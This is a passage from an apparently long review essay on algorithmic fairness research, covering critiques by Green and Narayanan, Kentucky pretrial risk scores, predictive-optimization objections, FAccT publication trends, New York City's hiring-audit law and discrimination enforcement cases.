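Green calls efforts to address the base rates the relational response and efforts to address the consequences the structural response. He takes both from legal scholars who faced similar dilemmas about equality. Martha Minow observed that treating everyone alike can preserve past disadvantage, while special treatment can stigmatise the people it is meant to help. She proposed changing the social arrangements that turn a difference between people into a disadvantage. Joseph Fishkin argued that contests for a few valuable opportunities are bitter because so much depends on winning. In Green's example, college admissions would matter less if there were more routes to a comfortable life without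 a degree.

### Applying the method to pretrial detention

A reformer who uses Green's method starts by asking whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green accepts that ordinary fairness criteria are appropriate. For pretrial detention he answers yes to both. He traces the racial gap in reoffending to discrimination, and detention takes away people's freedom, makes conviction more likely and harms their later employment.

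The next step is to look for reforms. On the relational side, Green cites evidence that wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and he suggests repealing laws that criminalised behaviour to subjugate minorities. On the structural side, courts could detain fewer people regardless of risk, or respond to a high risk score with practical help. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

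The reformer considers algorithms only at this point. A risk score may be useless or harmful, but other software may help. Several American states use algorithms to clear criminal records faster, and statistical analyses have supported campaigns against police stop-and-frisk searches. Green also recommends running experiments, before a tool is used, to see how people respond to its advice.

### Does the conflict disappear?

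The relational half of the argument is mathematically sound, since the theorems depend on unequal base rates. But changes to schools and housing take years to affect crime, and a judge has to decide today's cases with current base rates. Equal base rates also wouldn't guarantee equal error rates, as Hedden's example of the two rooms showed.

The structural half reduces the harm a flag does but doesn't change the error rates. Chouldechova's formula for the gap in average penalties gives the size of the reduction. The earlier false positive rates were 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B. If a flag means 60 days in jail, people who would not have reoffended spend an average of 18 days in jail in group A and 4.5 days in group B, a gap of 13.5 days. If the county cuts detention to 10 days, the gap falls to 2.25 days, but these people are still four times as likely to go to jail in group A.

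The theorem also applies if the court detains only people facing violent charges, because the charge then sorts people into two classes just as a score would. The problem goes away completely only if the court detains nobody. A county that replaces jail with help, such as supported housing, but has 100 places for 300 people who qualify must still choose whom to help, and fairness criteria can conflict over that choice too.

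So Green's method mostly moves the conflict rather than resolving it, and he concedes much of this. He writes that the method provides no "precise roadmap for reform" and does not escape all conflicts of value, and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust. He expects defenders of formal fairness to answer no to his opening questions even about pretrial detention. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in the answers, but this leaves open how people should decide.

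The new choice can still be better. If ending detention for lesser charges does not increase crime, a county can do it without first deciding which error rates to equalise. The theorems do not cover such reforms, and people who debate only the score would not consider them.

### Narayanan on the record of the fairness movement

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* and calls the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) starts from a hypothetical in which ProPublica found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge. He asks why these objections received less attention than the racial gap.

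His answer is that fairness suited every member of a broad coalition. Computer scientists got a well-defined technical problem, and legal scholars got new puzzles under existing discrimination law. Journalists got a story that readers grasped at once, and civil rights groups got a new way to draw attention to old inequalities. Some advocates hoped to achieve redistribution through technical standards, without a partisan fight. Companies found the topic much less threatening than calls for systemic reform, and could respond with vague principles and small technical changes.

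Narayanan's main example of the result is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When reporters digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the same applicant a much higher score. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity falls mainly on poorer applicants. A fairness criterion that covers one system at a time cannot detect this unequal burden.

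Narayanan argues that harm from algorithms persists partly because a statistical disparity is often a symptom of a broken institution, which needs its own reform movement, and partly because people have no effective way to appeal. In the Netherlands, an automated system flagged parents for welfare fraud, and the scandal led the whole cabinet to resign in 2021. Appeals need human staff, so they reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

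The remaining cause is political disagreement that scholarship cannot settle. In 2016, reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far a company must make up for the effects of past segregation. He criticises fairness researchers for doing little to change public opinion.

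Narayanan concludes that the movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He does credit it with some successes, such as Amazon abandoning a résumé screener with a gender bias and Facebook changing how it targets advertisements, which he attributes to public scrutiny and legal pressure. This is an informed insider's judgement based on well-known cases, not a systematic count. He does not estimate how much harm there would have been without the movement, and he admits that it is hard to test whether small fairness fixes delay deeper reform.

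### Algorithmic bureaucracies

The "category error" in Narayanan's title is treating fairness as a property of an algorithm when it belongs to the whole system that makes the decision. He proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software together set goals, turn them into policies and apply those policies to individual cases.

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom argued that administrators choose values and policies together, by comparing a few options, rather than ranking their values first and then looking for the policy that best serves them. He thought people cannot say how much security they would give up for freedom until they face two particular policies that offer different amounts of each. Administrators therefore count a policy as good if they can agree on it, even when they disagree about its purpose. Two county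 officials might both support supervised release, one because it is cheaper than jail and the other because it keeps families together, without having to decide how many dollars a month at home is worth.

A developer who trains a model does need something like that number, or at least a single outcome to predict. If officials don't choose one, the developer will, perhaps based on what is in the data. Narayanan thinks this has happened in organ transplantation, where algorithms came to favour saving the most lives or years of life over other principles, with little public debate. He wants institutions to state their goals openly but revise them as they see what policies a model produces.

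He also doubts that software can simply replace the officials who apply a policy, because no policy anticipates every case. He imagines a future "street-level algorithm" that could explain its decisions, correct errors in a person's file and pass unfamiliar cases to a human. Until such systems exist, he wants predictive tools to support officials, not replace them. The fairness of the outcome then depends heavily on what the officials do.

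### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky has used points-based risk scores for defendants since 1976. Under the version introduced in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions that year, hoping judges would release more people.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had fully complied, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants they released would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The share of all defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 points, but The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson told its reporter that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

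The reform also helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Narayanan quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within a county, the two groups saw similar increases in release.

A racial gap in release rates can appear even when no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges everywhere release 60% of each group. A reform then raises the rate to 80% for both groups in a rural county with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, but changes nothing in a city with 500 of each. Across both places, judges now release about 73% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants, a gap of nearly ten points, although the score is the same everywhere.

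Geography may not explain everything, since a 2019 study reported by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges overrode moderate-risk scores more often for Black defendants. Later work by Albright separates the effect of the score from the effect of the advice that comes with it. Between 2011 and 2013, the system's recommendations to judges changed while the risk predictions they saw stayed the same. The recommendations had their own effect on bail decisions, which an audit of the predictions would have missed.

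Judges may still have good reasons to depart from the score. Narayanan cites later research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges often do so for moral reasons the algorithm's designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. He also reports that in one setting, 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it did not have. An institution would need to identify those judges to make good decisions.

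### How much crime justifies a month in jail?

Even a court with perfectly compliant judges has to decide how high a risk justifies detention. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), tried to work this out. American constitutional law allows detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. They interpret this as requiring, at a minimum, that detention prevent more harm than it causes:

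chance of the crime × harm of the crime > harm of the detention

They compared the harms without putting a price on them by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and class, and people with experience of jail or crime gave similar answers.

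By this standard, a month in jail is justified only if it is expected to prevent harm at least as bad as an aggravated assault. Existing tools cannot identify people who pose that much risk. In a validation study of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Arrests miss some crimes, but allowing for this does not change the conclusion. If arrests captured only 46% of violent crimes, the share solved in the FBI statistics that Chouldechova consulted, the court would still have to detain about 18 people to prevent one.

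Imagined choices in a survey may not reflect real suffering, and the calculation leaves out wider effects such as public fear and the expense of jails. A more basic dispute is over how much a detainee's suffering should count relative to a victim's. A court that detains 40 people to prevent one offence as bad as an aggravated assault is in effect giving each detainee's welfare at most a fortieth of the weight it gives the victim's. Stevenson and Mayson argue that such a discount is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit that the intuition behind it is strong.

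Their result changes the COMPAS dispute. If almost nobody poses enough risk to justify detention, making wrongful detentions equally common among Black and white defendants addresses a secondary problem, because it would spread the harm more evenly without justifying it.

### The case against predictive optimization

Narayanan and three co-authors had already made a broader argument about prediction in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them on that basis. The definition excludes welfare eligibility formulas that officials wrote by hand and models that copy past human decisions. They identified 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely.

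| System | What it is supposed to predict | What it actually predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Rearrest or missed court dates | Release and bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeat referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Measures of success at the firm | Interview or job offer |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Re-enrolment or graduation | Support for students |
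| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loans and interest rates |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | An assessment of high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Place in a care programme |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Insurance offer and price |

They raise seven objections against each system. One is the mismatch between the second and third columns, and another comes from the impossibility theorems. The others are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, training data differ from the population a tool is used on, social outcomes are hard to predict, people cannot effectively contest decisions, and people change their behaviour to suit the system.

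The most fundamental objection is about decisions. Two students may have the same high risk of dropping out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring can help only the first, but a model that predicts dropout ranks them equally. Setting a higher bail can even make a defendant more likely to reoffend, which is the outcome the court wants to avoid. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) discuss how to move from prediction problems to intervention problems, in which the aim is to estimate what an action will change.

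Some of the evidence for the other objections is also strong. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. A proposed score for kidney transplants would have allocated organs by how long patients were likely to live afterwards. Patients whose kidneys failed at a young age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their kidneys. This was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

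Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system overcomes these problems, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published 2024 version, they write instead that it fails "on its own terms", meaning by its developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

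The evidence is uneven across the eight systems. In their draft, Wang and colleagues mark it as partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, including all seven for Velogica. They attribute this largely to secrecy and a lack of research, which supports placing the burden of proof on developers but does not show that the systems are defective. The claim that engineers cannot fix the flaws also depends partly on the definition of predictive optimization. A developer could estimate the effects of decisions or use a simple model that people can check, but Wang and colleagues say that such changes move a system away from predictive optimization.

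A tool can also fall short of its advertising and still be better than the judge or rule it replaces. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation in which algorithmic predictions reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. That is a large potential benefit to give up, although Kentucky's experience suggests that a simulation in which decisions follow the algorithm will overstate what a court achieves. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and they suggest several alternatives, including lotteries among qualified applicants and published eligibility categories.

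They leave out calls to overhaul whole institutions because no single official can carry these out, which makes them easy for officials to dismiss. Green's method includes these larger reforms and faces this difficulty.

### The need for a decision rule

An official who accepts every criticism of risk scores still has to release or detain the next defendant. Green's questions can widen the range of options but do not rank them, so two people could apply his method in good faith and disagree about whether to spend a budget on housing, treatment or schools. A fairness criterion may be the wrong test, but an outsider can check whether an institution has met it. Broad institutional judgements are harder to check, and an agency could use them to defend whatever it already does.

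Narayanan recognises part of this problem. He says the critics who followed the early fairness researchers engaged too little with technical detail, which left them with blunt questions such as whether to build a system at all. He calls for more cost–benefit analysis of matters that institutions now decide by intuition, including the cost of human oversight and decisions' effects on third parties.

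One example is the choice between better predictions and wider access. Suppose 30% of the people eligible for a programme urgently need it, and the budget covers 1,000 places. A lottery would reach about 300 people in urgent need. If building a model uses up the money for 200 places, and 35% of the people it selects are in urgent need, the programme reaches only 280. If 50% are in urgent need, the programme reaches 400, and the model is worth the cost. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving predictions.

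This enthusiasm for measurement is compatible with his admiration for Lindblom, who denied that people can rank their values in the abstract. Stevenson and Mayson gave respondents a concrete choice between a burglary and a number of days in jail, which is close to how Lindblom thought people discover what they value. Narayanan warns that cost–benefit analysis can hide value judgements and neglect who bears the costs, and that opponents of regulation have often exploited it because the costs of rules are easier to count than the benefits. An institution that uses such figures therefore has to publish the weights behind them, including how it weighs a detainee's month in jail against a stranger's safety.

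## How far the field turned, why, and with what results

Green and Narayanan are prominent advocates of studying institutions, but the views of two people do not show that the field followed them. Counts of published papers are better evidence, and they suggest that work in law and social science grew alongside formal work on fairness rather than replacing it.

### What the publication counts show

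Most of the work published at the FAccT conference from 2018 to 2021 was technical, and most of it addressed fairness. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) coded all 224 papers and extended abstracts from those years by topic, method and discipline, and a paper could have several codes. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability of 26% each, and long-term impact of 17%. The study classed 61% as science or engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and 10% as law.

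Laufer and colleagues looked for changes over time with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Accountability grew as a topic every year. Law, social science and ethics also grew, and a surge in 2021 made them one of the largest themes overall. The size of the change is harder to judge, because the researchers rescaled each topic around its own average before comparing years. On that scale, a topic that grew from 1% to 2% of the literature can look the same as one that grew from 10% to 40%. Most of the accountability work proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, and very little of it dealt with regulation or enforcement, so its growth did not necessarily mean more attention to institutions.

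Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, looked for formal work directly. They started with 416 papers from FAccT and 265 from AIES, a similar conference on AI and ethics, all from 2018 to 2022. After removing abstracts, they found 139 papers that specified both a formal definition of fairness and a model-based decision process, 87 of them from FAccT. Even if all 87 had appeared by 2021, they would make up only 39% of the papers that Laufer and colleagues coded, so many papers "about fairness" did not apply a formal definition to a decision. The yearly number of formal papers rose over the period, but both conferences also grew, so the share of formal papers could still have fallen.

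The turn looks weaker outside the specialist conferences. *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers on bias in AI from the past ten years, drawn from venues including FAccT, NeurIPS, AAAI (a general AI conference) and the main conferences on language processing. In 155 of the papers, the only definition of bias was mathematical or technical. Ninety-four of those came out in the last five years, after earlier reviewers had urged researchers to go beyond such definitions. Only 20 of the 189 papers included advice on using their results in real systems. *Algorithmic Fairness over the Years* (Oloo and Lenders, 2025) covers 1,570 papers from computer science and law, but concentrates on which populations and countries researchers study.

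FAccT's stated scope has widened. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces it from fairness in machine learning, the subject of the 2014 workshop, to a 2026 call for papers that includes governance, law, policy and philosophy. The conference has also grown, from 218 papers accepted out of 812 submissions in 2025 to 325 out of 985 in 2026, according to the program chairs' reports (FAccT, 2025; FAccT, 2026). The 2026 report also gives the main focus of each accepted paper.

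| Main focus, 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

The available counts cannot settle whether formal fairness research makes up more or less of the conference now than in 2021, although the conference appears to have left formal criteria behind. The categories do not separate formal work from social research. A paper on evaluation might calculate error rates by race or interview patients about a diagnostic tool. The figures also do not show a trend, because in 2025 authors could choose several focus areas, and more than half of all submissions used the one for evaluations, while the 2026 figures assign one area to each accepted paper.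 Comparing the 9% for law and policy with the 10% that Laufer and colleagues classed as law would be just as misleading if used to conclude that law's share had not changed.

### Divided labour or a change of mind?

Formal work continued. In 2020 theoretical computer scientists began meeting at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, an annual conference for mathematical research on computing and society. Multicalibration gave them a new family of problems. The limit theorems of Elzayn and Goldin, Smola and Smola, and Than all date from 2026.

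Citation patterns fit a division of labour within the field better than a change of mind. If the field had changed its mind, many of the people who wrote formal papers would have stopped writing them. Under a division of labour, they would have carried on, perhaps at other conferences, while newcomers brought new subjects. Laufer and colleagues used an algorithm to find clusters of papers that cite each other heavily. The algorithm put fairness in machine learning in one cluster, and social science, ethics and accountability in another. The most-cited paper in the first cluster was Hardt and colleagues' work on equalized odds, and the most-cited in the second was Selbst and colleagues' paper on abstraction traps.

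Some researchers did move from formal work toward social critique. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had worked on formal definitions of fairness before they co-wrote the abstraction traps paper. Narayanan, who judges the fairness movement "only minimally effective", is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind. Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove the impossibility theorem for scores, also co-wrote *Four Years of FAccT*. His example shows that a researcher can take an interest in the field's social side without rejecting its mathematics. A proper test would follow a large sample of researchers over time, which none of these reviews does.

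Laufer and colleagues emailed a survey to 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Respondents rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit, but behind three other topics for its effect on the world and its priority for the future. Three quarters of them had a background in science or engineering, so the lower ratings did not come only from social scientists judging a rival discipline. But with a response rate of 6.5%, people with strong feelings could easily dominate the results. The written answers described hostility between people who valued incremental improvement and people who thought only radical change counted, and one respondent reported "true disdain towards engineers".

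Relations may have improved since. In the summer of 2025, Dudy and colleagues ran an online poll in which 128 participants voted on statements about FAccT. A majority agreed that the conference was good at fostering respectful exchange between disciplines, but opinions were mixed on its practical impact and on the role of industry. These participants also selected themselves, and their number equalled only about 6.5% of the membership of the conference's main online channel.

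### The earlier rise and fall of test fairness

The history of educational and employment testing offers a check on the idea that impossibility theorems drove researchers away from formal criteria. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, describe how researchers in that field defined fairness mathematically, proved that their definitions conflicted, and then largely gave up the project.

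The work began after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal funds. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary proposed the first quantitative definition of test bias, under which a test is biased against a group if the formula that predicts performance from scores is consistently wrong for that group. For example, if a college's formula predicts a grade average of 2.8 for Black students who go on to average 3.0, the test is biased against them. Cleary checked the SAT, an American college entrance test, at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias.

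Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that an unbiased formula could still produce unfair selection. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. A college that admits 40 people from a group in which 50 would succeed has a ratio of 0.8, and by his standard it should have the same ratio for every other group.

In the same year, Richard Darlington expressed these ideas as correlations so that he could compare them. Here ρ(A,R) is the correlation between group and test score, ρ(A,Y) is the correlation between group and later performance, and ρ(R,Y) is the correlation between score and performance. Each criterion specifies how strongly group and score may be correlated. The last column assumes that ρ(A,Y) is 0.2 and ρ(R,Y) is 0.5.

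| Criterion | Required value of ρ(A,R) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on the score except through performance | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 | 0 |

Hutchinson and Mitchell think the translation of Cleary's criterion holds only if the variables are normally distributed. No test can meet both Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria unless it predicts performance perfectly (ρ(R,Y) = 1) or the groups perform equally well (ρ(A,Y) = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later.

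Research continued after Darlington's proof. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without recommending it. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered a condition equivalent to equalized odds. As far as Hutchinson and Mitchell can tell, work on quantitative definitions stopped only after that issue.

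The participants' own explanations were mostly about values. Thorndike and Linn pointed out that each criterion contained a value judgement that statistics could not make. Petersen and Novick thought that parity between groups could endorse the discrimination it was meant to correct. They preferred to maximise expected utility, counting greater equality of opportunity as one of the benefits. Looking back in 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing". Researchers had found no agreed way to decide whether a test was fair, and their views often differed from the public's.

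Formal work on test fairness continued for five years after the proof, which suggests that a theorem alone does not end a research programme. It may contribute more slowly, by showing researchers that the remaining choice is about values. But similar theorems had different results in the two periods. Formal work on test fairness nearly stopped after 1976, while formal work on algorithmic fairness was still growing years after 2016. This is only one comparison, and the newer field has many more researchers, more places to publish and companies that want its tools. Hutchinson and Mitchell were also looking for parallels, since they wrote the history as a warning to machine learning researchers.

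### Did the theorems cause the turn?

Hoze's blog essay *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem* gives the popular account, that the mathematics "broke AI ethics" and the field lost faith in formal fairness. The dates fit, since the theorems appeared in 2016 and 2017 and the abstraction traps paper in 2019. Hoze also points out that the people who proved the theorems now work on other problems, but that is weak evidence of lost faith, because researchers usually move on once they have settled a question.

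The arrival of new disciplines fits the dates equally well. Lawyers and social scientists took part in FAccT from its first meeting in 2018, and they brought decades-old questions from their own fields, such as whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Their main objections did not depend on the theorems. Their arrival also explains why formal work continued, because newcomers can add subjects to a field without persuading anyone to drop the old ones.

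Distrust of companies is another possible cause. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that technology firms sponsor the conference to certify their commitment to ethics, and that their presence keeps its research technical and apolitical. Its main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited the hiring platform Pymetrics. Four of that paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The company funded the university researchers, who agreed to examine only the criteria it gave them. In return, the researchers saw source code that outsiders normally cannot.

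Young and colleagues support their case with research on medicine and tobacco, where industry funding was associated with results that favoured the funder, but they do not compare funded and unfunded papers at FAccT. If they are right, industry money slowed the turn, while distrust of that money pushed some critics towards politics and regulation. The distrust is easy to document, since several of Laufer and colleagues' respondents complained about industry influence, and in 2021 a group of FAccT members objected that authors did not have to disclose their funding. Yet in the 2025 poll, 72% of participants disagreed with ending financial support for attendees as a way to reduce reliance on sponsors, and 3% agreed.

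Disappointing deployments probably contributed to the turn too, though some of the best-known disappointments came after it. Megan Stevenson's 2018 finding that Kentucky's judges largely ignored their risk scores came early enough to influence the first critics. New York City's hiring-audit law took effect in 2023, so it cannot explain a change that was visible by 2021.

The arrival of new disciplines has the most support of these causes, because it explains both why new subjects appeared and why work on the old ones continued. The theorems may have helped bring those disciplines in, since computer scientists who had proved that they could not satisfy every fairness criterion at once had a reason to ask lawyers and philosophers which one to give up. Interviews with the early organisers would test this better than more counts of papers.

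### New York City's hiring-audit law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must pay for an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 15% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

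The impact ratio measures how far a tool is from demographic parity, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. A New York employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the number, although it may be breaking other laws.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. Five months after the law took effect, they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Wright and colleagues explain that nobody outside a company can tell from a missing report whether it is breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". The employer may have no tool, may have one that falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. The law covers a tool only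 if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Two employers can buy the same software, and only the one that gives the score the most weight needs an audit.

Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with lower ratios have a financial reason to keep them private. The largest fine for failing to publish is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get ratios below 0.8. If only ten employers publish, all from the other 60, the public won't see any of the low ratios.

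Enforcement was also weak. The city's consumer protection agency enforced the law in response to complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the state comptroller later reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), treats the comptroller's findings as a warning to employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit report under the law and had found only 44 by early November 2024.

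The law put a formal criterion into practice, and its problems were institutional. A better formula would not have made employers publish audit results. The law placed the duty on employers, although vendors usually hold the data and code auditors need, and it created no central place to file reports. Still, the formula gave auditors something to calculate, and a requirement to consider the social context of hiring would have been harder to enforce.

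### Fifteen enforcement actions

Unlike job applicants, courts and regulators can compel companies to hand over information. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports 15 American cases about discriminatory algorithms, found by searching legal databases and government websites. At least six had settled by May 2025.

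| System | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRent tenant screening | Low scores for Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers | $2.28 million and changes to the scoring of voucher holders |
| Meta housing advertisements | Delivery that depended on race and sex | $115,054 penalty and a new system to even out delivery |
| Rite Aid facial recognition | False shoplifting alerts, especially for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers | Five-year ban on using the technology |
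| COMPAS in New York parole decisions | Scores that ignored how much young prisoners had matured | Settlement |
| Apple Card | Worse credit terms for women | No unlawful discrimination found |

Some of these remedies rely on formal fairness methods. Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who saw it, and to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Because Meta lacked data on race, the settlement provided for estimating it from surnames and addresses. The Rite Aid ban is closer to what critics of technical fixes recommend. Part of the argument in the SafeRent case was that credit history is a poor predictor of whether rent will be paid when a voucher guarantees the payment. That argument required knowledge of the voucher programme that comparing error rates would not have provided.

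American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first presents statistical evidence of the harm. The defendant can answer that the practice is a business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business about as well.

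Courts generally want a difference that is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. A firm that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has an impact ratio of 0.6, but a difference of two hires could easily be due to chance. A firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Chien, Zink and Chen complain that machine learning researchers often treat the four-fifths rule as the whole legal test.

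Chien, Zink and Chen argue that formal research could help most with the last step, the search for an alternative. Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while treating groups differently, as Rodolfa and colleagues found when they evened out recall with almost no loss of accuracy. A plaintiff needs to find such a model for the defendant's business, often without the defendant's data. They also ask for ways to trace bias through chains of scores, as when a credit score feeds into a tenant score, and for methods that work when records are missing. Mortgage lending shows how much disclosure helps. Lenders must report loan data to the government, and plaintiffs suing Navy Federal Credit Union could cite research based on those reports.

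Disparate-impact claims have had less federal support since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give them low priority. Workers and tenants can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it for housing in 2015. The private cases against State Farm, Workday and Navy Federal were all pending in May 2025. But federal agencies had brought three of the six settled cases, and private plaintiffs rarely have an agency's power to investigate before they sue. The order does not cover intentional discrimination, such as the recruiting software that, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

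A settlement does not prove discrimination, and a search of legal databases misses many cases. But in these 15 actions, lawyers used statistical measures together with knowledge of institutions, and they were less concerned than academics about which approach to fairness is right.

### Is the critical literature too hard to act on?

A respondent in Laufer and colleagues' study complained that FAccT scholarship was "all about [criticism] now" and asked whether the community wanted to do things or complain about them. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) develop this complaint into a philosophical argument in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*. They contrast "sociotechnical dogmatism", the belief that better technology will solve social problems, with "sociotechnical skepticism", which emphasises the harm that technology does. They apply the word "dogmatism" only to the optimists, but they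 find the strongest critics just as rigid, calling the skeptical narrative "reflexively in opposition".

Watson and colleagues break the optimists' case into four premises: people can establish the relevant facts, there are values by which to judge those facts, the judgement will be favourable on balance, and technology is an important reason for this. Moderate critics reject one or both of the last two. For example, they might accept that a hiring tool finds good workers but think the harm to rejected applicants is too great. The most radical critics also doubt that anyone can establish facts and values. Watson and colleagues argue that these critics therefore have no grounds for recommending any policy, because they cannot say that one outcome is better than another.

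Their alternative, sociotechnical pragmatism, is to judge a particular system by its consequences in a particular setting, compared with what would otherwise happen. Without an algorithm, decisions often follow a bureaucratic rule with faults of its own. For instance, a housing office that gave priority to families with incomes under $20,000 would treat a family earning $19,900 very differently from one earning $20,100. A score could reflect small differences in need. Watson and colleagues cite research by Johnson and Zhang on housing vouchers and school funding, which found that such categories have drawbacks and that predictive algorithms might reduce inequality.

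They also defend putting numbers on trade-offs. If no available model can be made fairer without becoming less accurate, choosing one implies some weighting of fairness against accuracy, even if nobody writes it down. This is a good argument against refusing to measure anything, but it is less useful when the measures themselves are in dispute, as they are for risk scores based on arrests.

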